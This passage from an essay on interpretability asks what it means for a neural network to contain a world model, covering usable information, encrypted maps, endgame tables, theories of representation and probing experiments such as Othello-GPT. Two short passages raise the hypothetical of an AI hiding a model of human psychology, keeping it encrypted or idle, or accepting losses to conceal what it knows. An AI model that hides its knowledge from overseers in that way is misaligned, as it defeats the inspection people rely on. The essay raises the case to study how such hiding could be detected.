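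I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If the class V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and Flint's rock has a lot of it. A smaller class can give a very different result.

Suppose a lamp in the hall has a switch at each end, wired in the usual way so that flipping either one changes the lamp. The vacuum cleaner's camera sees both switches but not the lamp. With 1 for "up" and "on", there are four equally likely cases:

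| Left switch | Right switch | Lamp | Both switches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two switches together determine whether the lamp is on, so their mutual information with the lamp is one bit. But if V contains only linear decoders, which turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability, the usable information is zero. The best such decoder outputs 0.5 in every case, because neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp.

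Suppose the robot's network computes one more activation, which is 1 if both switches are up and 0 otherwise. The lamp is then left + right − 2 × both, a weighted sum that a linear decoder can learn. The usable information rises to one bit, even though the network has received no new observation. Usable information can therefore increase when a system turns raw data into a model, a property Flint found missing from mutual information.

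### A definition with two routes

Li and colleagues build a restriction on the decoder into their state-only definition of a world model. They set it out in a diagram, here labelled for a robot vacuum cleaner:

```
  camera image       activations      motor commands
       X  ---- f₁ --->  Z  ---- f₂ --->  Y
       ^                |
       | α              | g
       |                v
       W  ---- φ ---->  M
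  real room          position on
                     a floor plan
```

W is the world, and α is the process of observation that turns it into the network's input X. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations Z, and the rest, f₂, turns these into output Y. The decoder g takes the activations to a simplified model M. The function φ goes to M directly from the world, as a person would who looked at the room and marked the robot's position on a plan. The activations contain a world model if both routes from W to M give the same result,

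φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state of the world w, or nearly the same result, since real networks are rarely exact.

Without further conditions, every network would meet this definition, because we could pick any decoder and define φ as the output of the longer route. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ each to come from a class of simple functions named in advance. The decoder g might have to be linear, or to read just one neuron. The function φ might have to be understandable to a person, although they admit that this is vague. Restricting φ excludes labels as contrived as Putnam's, here applied to the world. Restricting g matters because a very complicated decoder would show only that the input contained the information and that the network hadn't destroyed it.

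One example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, where a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here M is the reviewer's attitude, φ is the judgement of a human reader, and g just reads that neuron.

Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple decoder can read it directly from the input. The lamp meets this condition, because a linear decoder can read the lamp's state from the network's activations but not from the two switches. Language models are a less obvious case. Researchers have found linear maps of the world in their activations, but simple counts of which words appear near which others already capture relations such as country and capital in a rough linear form. Li and colleagues say that showing these maps are learned in their sense would take more work.

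Their other example relies on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose a system's state takes n numbers to describe, and we record just one quantity over time. Under mild conditions, any 2n + 1 successive readings determine the full state, and the reconstructed states form a smoothly distorted copy of the original ones. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. Any five consecutive inputs therefore already contain a picture of the pendulum's motion, so finding that picture inside a network trained to predict the next reading would be less impressive than it might look.

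Comparing decoders for X and Z is fair only if they are about equally powerful. A linear decoder has one weight for each number it reads, so it is more flexible if it reads a million pixels than if it reads a hundred activations. Where this difference matters, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and training the decoder on its output. If the decoder can't recover the model from that output, the trained network has probably done something useful.

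They add two conditions that relate the model to the network's output. A model is *emergent* if no simple decoder can read it from the output. This excludes unsurprising cases, such as finding the reviewer's attitude inside a network trained to report it. A model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the network's behaviour. When researchers fixed the value of the neuron in the review network, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable text depending on that value.

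For a system with memory, the "learned" condition depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the current picture, a camera that saves all its pictures would meet the condition, because its recordings contain much more about the flat than that picture does. To exclude the recordings, we have to compare the internals with everything the camera has seen so far. But this can be too strict. Suppose an owner carries a robot through every flat by the same route, so that the tenth reading always shows whether the kitchen door is open. A robot that copied the readings onto a floor plan would have a good map, but the map wouldn't count as learned because a linear decoder could read the same map from the list of readings.

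### An encrypted map

Simple decoders exclude the rock and the camera, but they also exclude some systems that clearly have a map. Suppose a vacuum cleaner stores the plan of each flat as a string of bits m. For every new flat it generates a random key k of the same length and keeps only the key and the encrypted plan

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. When the robot needs part of the plan, it decrypts that part, works out its next move and deletes the result. It finds its way round every flat, and if someone shuts a door, it plans a new route.

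Each bit of the plan depends on two stored bits exactly as the lamp depends on its two switches. Between moves, a linear decoder therefore gets zero bits of usable information about the flat from the robot's memory, although the memory contains the entire plan and the robot uses it all day. (The key has to be new each time. If the robot used the same key everywhere, each stored bit would be either the true one or its opposite, in the same way in every flat, and a linear decoder could easily learn which.)

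A decoder with one hidden layer could recover this plan, just as one additional activation was enough for the lamp. But if the robot used a modern cipher with a 128-bit key instead, nobody would expect to train a probe to break it from examples. A short program could still decrypt the plan at once if its programmers knew the robot's cipher and where it keeps the key. These facts are the same for every flat, so the decoder's builders may include them.

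A second robot carries an encrypted plan but can't use it, because its owner keeps the key. An unrestricted decoder still recovers the plan by trying the 2¹²⁸ possible keys until one produces something that looks like a floor plan. The decoding program is short, so its length doesn't distinguish the two robots, but at a trillion keys per second it could take about 10¹⁹ years to run. Chloe Thompson ran into this problem in a comment on Flint's essay. She proposed measuring a region's knowledge of a fact x as K(x) − K(x | r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the region's state r. She withdrew the proposal because it ignores how long the program takes to run.

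The restrictions give different results for the cases so far:

| What the system stores | Any decoder | Linear decoder | Short program | Short and fast program | Decoder limited to what the system can compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain map | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The rat's list of moves | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| An encrypted map and its key | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
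| An encrypted map without the key | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |

Only the last column matches intuition in every row. The wall-following rat fails there because nothing in it tracks its position, so it couldn't turn its list of moves into a map. The robot with the key passes because it decrypts the plan itself. Flint's rock would fail too, because no part of it reads the marks on its surface.

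This suggests that the test should measure whether the system can access the information, and that the experimenter's ability to access it is only a rough guide. The decoder g in Li and colleagues' diagram should then be allowed about as much computation as f₂, the part of the network that turns the activations into output. Linear decoders are a reasonable first choice because each unit in a network's next layer usually begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so a linear decoder approximates what the network can pick up in a single step. But a large network may have dozens of layers left, which together can compute things that a linear decoder can't.

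Given his purpose, Flint also has reason to measure how accessible the information is to the system itself, because a recording worries him less than a model the system can act on. A test that used only linear decoders would miss an encrypted model of human psychology that the AI could decrypt at will, though such a model should worry him more than either a recording or a model that anyone can read.

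However, easy access isn't enough to make stored information powerful. When a commenter suggested that a thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it, Flint replied with the example of someone who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood every night. The notches are very simple to read, but they are far less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even one in a complicated file format. Part of the difference is in what the two objects represent. The notches record past states of the moon, while the textbook gives the rule by which one state leads to the next. Restricting the decoder can't make up for the absence of that rule from the notches.

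It is also hard to say what a very general system can compute. A language model given the rat's list of moves as text, together with the rat's rule, might well be able to draw the walls if asked. The language model, given enough time, could then use the list as a map, but the rat could not. Researchers would have to specify how many computational steps the decoder may take, for instance as many as the system itself takes before its next action. They usually don't know which operations a trained network performs, which is one reason they test it from outside.

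Researchers can start with a linear decoder and increase its power in stages, reporting at each stage how well the same kind of decoder does on the full history of inputs. If a simple decoder succeeds on the policy's internals but fails on the inputs, the policy has probably extracted the information about the environment itself. If both succeed only once the decoder is large, the result is much harder to interpret, because an encrypted map of the environment and a plain recording of the inputs could both produce it.

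## Lookup tables, compiled policies and information that is never used

Even a simple decoder can read a table of correct answers, because the answers are stored explicitly. Yet many people would deny that such a table contains a model of anything. The writer Gwern Branwen argued this in a comment on Neel Nanda's 2023 post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, which is about a network trained on the board game Othello.

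Gwern's example is the chess endgame database. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes public databases that solve endgames with up to seven pieces. To build one, a program starts from the checkmates and uses the rules of chess to work backwards until it has the result of every position under perfect play. The finished database is provably optimal, but Gwern writes that it contains no world model and no concept of chess that a person would recognise. The program that computed it needed a model, but nobody had to keep that model once the results were stored.

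Gwern expects something similar to happen to neural networks. A large network might plan with a rich model of the world, and engineers might then *distil* it by training a smaller, faster network to copy its choices. The copy could act just as well in its narrow job while keeping much less of the model. People who hoped to check what the system understood by examining its internals might find that the copy lacks the parts they had studied in the original.

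Real endgame databases are a slightly awkward example because most of them can't play chess on their own. The widely used Syzygy files store whether the side to move wins, draws or loses, along with a distance, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* explains as the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. In *Probing the Syzygy tablebase*, Andreas Matthies, who was adding the files to his chess engine, reports that he expected to hand over a position and get back the best move, but instead found code that generated moves, played them and took them back. The player as a whole therefore contains hand-written rules of chess, which are an exact transition function. Gwern's claim fits the stored file alone, or a different kind of database that lists a move for every position. Only a database of that second kind is a lookup table in the sense of a policy that needs no further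 computation.

### How much of the rules a table gives away

A small game shows what a decoder can get from such a table. Two players take turns removing counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Taking one counter is always legal. Taking two, three or four may each be legal or illegal, so there are eight possible games, and specifying one takes 3 bits.

For every pile, a computer can list whether the player to move wins, how many moves remain, and a best move. The number of moves counts both players' turns and assumes the winner hurries and the loser delays. The best move is the smallest winning take, or one counter if the position is lost. The table compares a game where players may take one or two counters with a game where they may also take four.

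| Pile | Result in both games | Best move in both games | Moves left (take 1 or 2) | Moves left (take 1, 2 or 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | take 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | win | take 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | loss | take 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | win | take 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | win | take 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | loss | take 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | win | take 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | win | take 2 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a decoder receives only the list of winning and losing piles. A pile of two is a win, and taking one counter would leave the opponent a winning pile of one, so taking two must be legal. A pile of three is a loss, so taking three can't be legal. But a pile of four is a win whether or not players may take four, since taking one leaves the opponent a losing pile of three. A longer list wouldn't show whether taking four is legal, because the losing piles are the multiples of three and taking four never leads from one of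 them to another.

The eight games produce six different lists of wins and losses. Four games each have a unique list and the other four share lists in pairs, so on average the list provides 2.5 of the 3 bits. The best moves also provide 2.5 bits if the decoder's builders know how the computer chose among winning moves. If they can't assume that the moves are good, they learn only that the listed takes are legal. For the two games in the table, they wouldn't learn whether players may take three or four.

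A decoder can recover the rules completely from the number of moves left. A player can finish the game in one move exactly when the whole pile is a legal take, so the decoder looks for the entries equal to 1. This works equally well when the legal takes can be any numbers up to 20, which makes 524,288 possible games. The decoder stores no answers and will work for games its builders never saw.

Such a table therefore passes the weights reading of the reconstruction test, in which the decoder compares systems built for different environments. Restricting the decoder's power makes no difference, because the decoder has almost nothing to do. The table fails the activations reading, since its contents don't change when someone plays a different game with it. Testing chess databases would require a database for each of many variants, perhaps with bishops and knights that move differently, because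 a decoder for ordinary chess alone could contain the rules itself. The decoder would probably recover each variant's rules, since the way a piece moves affects an enormous number of entries.

Gwern and a supporter of the test would agree about all of this. When Gwern denies that a database contains a world model, he means that no part of it calculates what follows from a move. The test requires only that someone else could work out the rules from the database's contents. This difference matters when the rules change. If players of the simpler game may now also take three counters, a program that stores the rules needs one correction and can recalculate everything else. In the list of best moves, five of the eight entries are now wrong, and nothing in the list connects them. A table also gives no answer for positions it doesn't contain. In the chess programming library python-chess, looking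 up a missing position produces an error, according to the documentation page *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*.

Another commenter under Nanda's post thought the distinction was artificial. He imagined a table, built from unlimited text, of how often each word follows every possible sequence of earlier words. He argued that this table could imitate ChatGPT even though it would contain only surface statistics. Nanda had described a world model as an algorithm with causal links and moving parts, and the reply to the commenter was that internal models generalise differently. This seems right for any table that people could build, but an unlimited table would already cover every case, leaving no new ones in which the difference could show.

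A policy compiled for many goals can preserve a great deal of information about its environment. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner might run a planner on a flat's floor plan, list the best first action for every room and goal, and ship only the list. If the goals included those in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a decoder could recover the flat's whole transition function from the list.

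### A button labelled "win"

Gwern's other example gives the opposite result under the test. He imagines a version of Othello in which a player can win on the first turn by pressing a button. An optimal agent learns to press the button and learns nothing else about Othello.

If we add the same button to the counter game, the best move is "press" for every pile in all eight games, so the list of best moves provides no information about which takes are legal. Harwood and colleagues' result that an optimal policy provides n log₂ m bits doesn't apply here because it treats the possible effects of all actions alike, whereas the button wins in every game.

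The endgame database shows that a system can hold information about its environment without anything that works like a model, while the button shows that optimal behaviour may require almost no such information. Anyone who argues that trained networks will lose their world models has to say whether the networks will also lose the information, because a decoder would succeed only if they kept it.

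Gwern raised the button in response to a proposal for keeping a readable model of the board inside a game-playing network. Nanda had said that a network trained to play Othello well seemed to have a much worse model of the board than one trained only to make legal moves. A reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing those layers, and adding new layers trained to win. Nanda replied that the new layers might not use the frozen model if simpler rules of thumb worked. Gwern expected the plan to fail in the limit of training, because an agent that maximises reward has no use for information about parts of the board that don't affect the reward, wherever that information comes from.

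Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that this limit is very relevant to practice. He asked for a proof that reinforcement learning converges in networks of this kind, and noted that developers stop training large language models well before convergence because continuing would waste computing power. He added that many different weight settings produce the same optimal policy, and that some may use a world model while others use heuristics. He thought researchers should ask which circuits training tends to build from a given starting network.

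Gwern conceded much of this for complex tasks. He expected most agents to stop short of the optimum and keep traces of what they learned earlier. He also doubted that anyone would train a large language model to control a robot for so long that it forgot most of its knowledge of the world. He stood by his prediction for specialised networks distilled from such a model. He added that engineers can prevent forgetting by rewarding the network for reconstructing the state.

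Turner's observation about the weights seems to me the most important point in the exchange, because it applies even to optimal policies. We can't infer from a policy's optimality whether a model produced it. The button example shows that an optimal agent doesn't need a model of Othello, but not that any particular agent lacks one, so we still have to examine the network to find out.

### Information without a job

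Suppose the reader's plan went wrong in the way Nanda feared, so that the frozen layers still compute the whole Othello board but the new layers don't use it. A decoder recovers the board perfectly from the frozen layers in every game, so the network passes the test, even though erasing the board would not change any of its moves. The second objection to the test is that information isn't a representation unless the system uses it as one.

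In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey puts this as a demand for a job description, arguing that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should explain what it does that a mere link in a causal chain doesn't. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger, but we can describe its job fully without mentioning representation. Ramsey is also unpersuaded that a network's weights "tacitly" represent whatever they dispose it to do. He does accept as representations the internal maps and models that a system uses as stand-ins for the things they describe. By this standard, an entry in the list of best moves resembles the firing pin, because it only triggers a move.

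Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan base the distinction on function. Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition, and that learning can give it this function. Suppose one of the vacuum cleaner's activations happens to rise near stairs. If training connects it to the brakes because stopping there earned more reward, it gains the function of indicating stairs. An activation that rose near stairs just as reliably but wasn't connected to anything would not have this function.

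Millikan calls the part of the system that responds to a state the state's consumer. On her account, the state represents roughly what has to be true for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why the arrangement exists. In "Biosemantics" (1989), her example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, sending other beavers into hiding. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because hiding has been useful only when danger was present. A decoder that relied on correlation might recover very little meaning from the slap.

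Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines the two elements. In Shea's account, a system's internal states stand in relations to the world, such as correlation or similarity of structure, and the system exploits some of these relations to achieve outcomes that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. Only the exploited relations give the states their content, which helps explain why the system succeeds or fails. The reconstruction test can reveal relations that someone could exploit, but it doesn't show whether the system exploits them.

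Scientists disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways researchers use the word. Some mean any state that carries information, some mean information that is relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and some mean only information the system actually uses. In an image classifier, for instance, a linear decoder can read an object's pose from the middle layers, even though the network learned only to name the object. The pose would count as represented under the first meaning and perhaps the second, but under the third only if it affected the output. At a conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster which meaning they used when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some reported publishing with a looser meaning than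 the one they thought with, and nobody reported publishing with a stricter one. The poll was informal and covered one audience, but its result fits the fact that it is harder to show that a system uses information than to show that it carries it.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' demands into criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a general problem for probing is that it relies on the information activations carry and neglects whether the model uses it. Researchers can address this with interventions, changing the activations and checking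 whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### When the picture is wrong

Any account based on information alone has difficulty meeting the requirement that a representation can be wrong. For example, people sometimes see a face in an electric socket. If the same brain state occurs for faces and for sockets, it carries the information that one or the other is present, which is true whenever the state occurs. Baker and colleagues explain that to call the state mistaken, we need a reason to think that its task is to detect faces.

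Their other example is a person wearing prism glasses that swap left and right, who at first reaches for things on the wrong side. The visual system carries as much information about where things are as it does without the glasses, so the amount of information can't explain the error.

The reconstruction test has the same weakness, because its builders fit the decoder to the true environment. Suppose a robot measures each hall it cleans but always stores a length 20 per cent too short. In a 5-metre hall it stores 4, drives 4 metres and leaves the last metre dirty. A decoder fitted to the true lengths learns to multiply the stored number by 1.25 and recovers the length of every new hall exactly. The robot therefore gets a perfect score even though it acts on the wrong lengths.

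Suppose that the motor routine also multiplies the stored number by 1.25. The robot then cleans the whole hall, and there is no longer any reason to call the number false, because it can be read as a length in an unusual unit. The two robots store the same numbers and the same decoder reads both, so whether the number is an error depends only on how the motors respond to it. This is Millikan's point about consumers, which a test of recoverability can't capture.

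The reconstruction test also doesn't show whether an occasional error is the policy's or the decoder's. A robot may skip an open bedroom because its floor plan shows the door shut, as it was yesterday. A good decoder returns yesterday's layout, and the test counts the difference from today's as an error. The score would be the same if the robot's plan were accurate and the decoder had misread it. A few such errors won't make a policy fail, since it can pass by meeting the threshold in most environments.

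One way to tell the two apart is to compare the decoded picture with the environment in which the robot's behaviour would make sense. Let E be the real flat and E* a flat in which the robot's choices would be good ones. If

d(D(I), E*) is small and d(D(I), E) is large,

then the robot has probably acted on a false picture, because the decoder's output explains what it did. To detect systematic errors such as the short halls, researchers would also have to fit the decoder to E* instead of E. But they would have to infer E* from the robot's behaviour, which requires assumptions about its goals and its competence. A robot may skip the bedroom because it believes the door is shut, or because it plans badly.

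*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a neural network that learns to classify pairs of inputs as same or different. Its workings almost match those of a simple circuit that makes this comparison. For one pair of different inputs, however, the relevant part of the network behaves as the circuit would for identical inputs, and the network gives the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs as the same, and this helps explain its answer.

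Some papers see no need to make the possibility of error a separate requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for belief, since a check for use already involves switching a model's internal truth values and seeing what happens to its answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it off the list, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. The example of the halls supports this position, since once we knew how the motors used the stored number, we could tell whether it was wrong without adding a further condition.

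### The chart that sank with the ship

If use matters so much, one could define representation or knowledge by its effects on action, without using decoders. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried this after rejecting definitions based on stored information. He starts from the idea that a system with knowledge has committed itself to the world being a certain way. For example, a computer that has to send one message to a satellite might begin with a fair chance of finding it wherever it is in the sky. As the computer locks on to a position, its chance of success rises if the satellite is there and falls if it is elsewhere.

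Flint turns this into a measurement by "kidnapping" the system, that is, moving it suddenly from its environment E to another environment E′. Its knowledge of E is the average, over many similar environments, of

(performance in E′ if it had been there from the start) − (performance in E′ after being moved from E).

Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan for a right turn, and someone replaces the right turn with a left turn at the last moment. The kart will take the left turn worse than if it had been approaching one all along. A kart that just drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course will do equally well either way, and so will the same kart with a hard drive that records all its sensor data. The measurement therefore attributes knowledge to the kart that plans but not to the one that only records, a distinction Flint's earlier definitions failed to make.

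Flint's measurement also attributes knowledge to a game table, if we count the table's construction as part of its time in the environment. A player who uses a table made for "take one or two" in a game that also allows taking three will take one counter from a pile of three. The opponent will then take the remaining two and win. With a table made for the new game, the player would have taken all three and won at once. The measurement therefore supports the reconstruction test against Gwern, because a stored answer can be just as specific to one environment as a model. In other cases, the measurement may attribute knowledge where there is none. For example, a kart that is already skidding to the right will also do badly if the turn changes, though its momentum isn't knowledge.

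Flint rejected the proposal for the opposite reason. In Flint's example, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses or copies the map. No action ever depends on it, so the ship's performance can't reveal any knowledge. Yet anyone on board could have watched the crew drawing the map accurately, and Flint finds it strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

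Flint strengthened this example in the comments on an earlier essay in the series. Suppose the ship is heading, unknown to the crew, into a storm that is certain to destroy it. The crew still seem to learn about the coast on the way, even though there was never any real prospect of someone using the chart. Unused knowledge also matters for his worry about deception, since a robot vacuum cleaner might leave its model of human psychology idle for a long time, or even accept losses to hide what it knows. If we counted knowledge only once it affected action, we would detect the model too late.

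### Available for use

A natural reply is that information only needs to be *available* for use. The crew of the doomed ship could have consulted the chart if they had met a reef, and the storm doesn't change this. Flint told a commenter that by knowledge he meant something both informative and ready for action, which is close to this view.

Wentworth's comment on the ship essay suggests how to make availability precise. He imagines an agent that chooses an action for every possible state of the world but must take the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. If someone gives him a paper with a different symbol for each kind, and he can act on the symbols, he no longer has to. On this approach, information is available if it widens the range of policies open to the system, even if the system never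 uses it. The chart widens the crew's range because they could steer differently along coasts they couldn't otherwise tell apart. The board picture in the frozen Othello layers doesn't widen the finished network's range, because the later layers, as trained, ignore it.

Whether information counts as available depends on what we allow the system to do to get at it. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The phrase has almost no effect on the person's behaviour until they learn the language. They use the case to show that strictly requiring information to be in use leaves out states that matter for learning. Similarly, engineers often retrain a network for a new task and rely on information that the original network never used. But if we allow retraining, the ignored board picture counts as available, and so does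 nearly anything else in the internals that a new layer could learn to read, including raw recordings.

Physical barriers raise a similar problem. In the discussion of Flint's essays, Chloe Thompson distinguishes a map locked in a safe from a pile of raw sensor readings that would take work to turn into a map. She would ignore the lock, since a map at the bottom of the ocean still seems to contain knowledge. Baker and colleagues describe a notion of usability on which information in one part of a brain isn't usable by another part if it can't get there. The disagreement partly depends on who counts as the user. Charlie Steiner similarly suggests that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to people who might come across them.

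For a trained policy, the most defensible rule is to hold the weights fixed and ask whether some input or goal would make its behaviour depend on the information. The ship's chart and Flint's idle model of human psychology qualify under this rule if some situation would prompt the system to act on them. The recorder on the wall-following rat doesn't qualify, because the rat can't consult it under any circumstances. Researchers can't try every input, though, so finding that a model has no effect in a thousand tests is weaker evidence than it looks if some untested situation might put the model to use.

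### Recoverable or not, used or not

Recoverability and use can occur in any combination:

| | The system uses it | The system doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| **A decoder can recover the environment from it** | The exploring rat's map, which it uses to plan a route | The board picture in frozen Othello layers that later layers ignore |
| **A decoder can't recover the environment from it** | Yesterday's floor plan, after someone has rearranged the flat | The sensor readings that a wall-following rat has already lost |

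The outdated floor plan belongs in the same cell as the rat's lost readings. It is detailed and the robot still follows it, and it fails the test only because it describes the wrong flat. The encrypted map with its key also belongs in that cell if the decoder is linear, but it belongs in the same cell as the exploring rat's map if the decoder can use the key.

How we classify the endgame table depends on what the player uses. Someone who follows a list of best moves uses every entry, and changing an entry changes the move. But the player never uses the rules that a decoder could recover from the list, and no single change to the list would make a new move legal. The table therefore belongs with the exploring rat's map if we treat it as a store of moves, and with the ignored Othello board if we treat it as a store of rules.

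## What probing experiments show under the test

In the invented cases so far, we could decide what information a robot stored and whether the robot used it. With a trained network, researchers need experiments to establish both. They fit a decoder to test whether the network's internals carry the information, then intervene on those internals to see whether the network uses it.

The experiments differ in what the decoder recovered, how simple the decoder was and whether an intervention followed, but they differ most in their environments. Some researchers used buildings or mazes that were new to the network. Others used a single game or city, and mostly recovered the changing state of an environment with fixed rules.

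### Blind agents in unfamiliar buildings

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that fits the reconstruction test most closely. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in 483 digital copies of real buildings. Each agent had to reach a goal, given the goal's position relative to its start. It had no camera or built-in mapping component, and sensed only how far it had moved and turned. In 18 new buildings, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time.

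The trained agents' routes were moderately efficient. The agents averaged 62.9 per cent on a measure that divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route and gives failed runs zero. Although they spent most of their time near walls, they did better than a hand-written agent that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. That agent scored 46 per cent, even with perfect advice about whether to turn left or right.

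An agent's memory consists of 3,072 activations that reset on every run, so any map of a new building can only be in those activations. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder, a multilayer neural network, to turn the final memory into a floor plan of everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They tested it in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder.

Accuracy was the area shared by the drawn and true plans, divided by the total area that either covered. It averaged 32.5 per cent for the trained network, and 12.5 per cent when the plan was decoded from the memory of an untrained network moved along the same paths. If the two plans cover equal areas, they share about 49 per cent of their area in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. The trained network's plans are therefore rough, and whether they pass the reconstruction test depends on the threshold.

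Part of the reconstructed floor plan also comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder's builders may include such regularities, but the second wall is not evidence of what the agent represents. The comparison with an untrained network also omits a useful control, which is to test the same decoder on a full list of the agent's movements. Everywhere the agent has walked must be open floor, so even that list would be enough to reconstruct part of the plan.

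However, the memory is selective. Decoders trained to recover the agent's past positions did worse on detours that had led nowhere. Wijmans and colleagues also copied the final memory into a second agent and gave it the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0 per cent, compared with the first agent's 62.9. Second agents that received an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, scored about 72, so the memory accounts for 13 points of the 22-point improvement. The memory helped as much on the return journey, and it let the second agent take shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

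This is good evidence that the memory contains something like a map. It is weaker evidence that the first agent used the map to navigate, because the researchers trained the second agent to use the copied memory. They did show that the first agent relied on its memory in general. With only the latest observation, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance improved as it could remember more steps, up to about a thousand.

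Two variations did not show such a map. For agents with a depth camera, the researchers found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be decoded from memory. They suggest that sight allowed simpler solutions. The researchers also trained blind agents in one building each, with fixed coordinates. These agents learned nearly the shortest routes in that building and failed every time in a new one. Anything they had learned about the building was in their weights, so it could help them pass only under the reading of the test that counts weights.

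### Mazes supplied as text

Most of the other experiments use a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens and computes activations for each one, layer by layer. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers to solve mazes written as text. Each text listed the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then the start and the target, and the network had to continue the text with the route.

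The researchers trained a linear probe for every possible wall, using the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the route. In their best network, which had about 9.6 million weights, the probes could reconstruct entire mazes from the second layer's activations. Each maze is a new environment, so the experiment suits the activations reading of the test.

But the input already states every connection, and a short program could draw the maze by looking for pairs of cells in the list. The network gathered the scattered list into one place, in a format a linear probe can read. That takes some computation, but much less than building a map from experience, as the blind agents did.

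The network also didn't always follow valid routes, even though probes could decode the maze. On new 6-by-6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time but kept to open connections only 84.0 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it usually reached the target by going through a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left interventions to future work, so their probes couldn't show whether the network used the maze it had encoded.

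Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) carried out the interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Earlier attempts to edit the model's representation of the maze with linear probes had failed, so they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They did not specify in advance what the features should represent, so they used decision trees to find which features indicated each connection in the maze.

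One of the two networks had a separate feature for each connection. The other represented each connection with two features, one much the same for every connection and one specific to that connection. An edit along a single direction found by a probe would disturb both features, which may be why the earlier edits failed. An intervention can therefore fail because the researchers edited the wrong thing, even if the network does use the information.

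Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a passage that wasn't in the maze and checked whether the network planned a route as if the passage existed. Switching features on changed the routes more reliably than switching them off. In the network with the two-part code, adding a passage worked in 35 per cent of cases, and removing one never worked. The removal tests required mazes with one more connection than the network had met in training, and it couldn't handle the longer text. Yet it could sometimes use an extra passage that the researchers added directly to its activations, so its later layers could evidently handle more connections than it could read in.

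The decision trees alone give little evidence that these features work as parts of a maze. They detect each connection from activations at the punctuation mark directly after it in the text, where the activations would be expected to reflect what the network had just read. The evidence that the features work as parts of a maze comes from the edited routes.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. One move can change squares far away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

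Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as A4, and had to predict the next one. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. After retraining without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain its success.

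They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers, in per cent. Its last row comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
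| One hidden layer, for black, white or empty | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | | | 0.4 |

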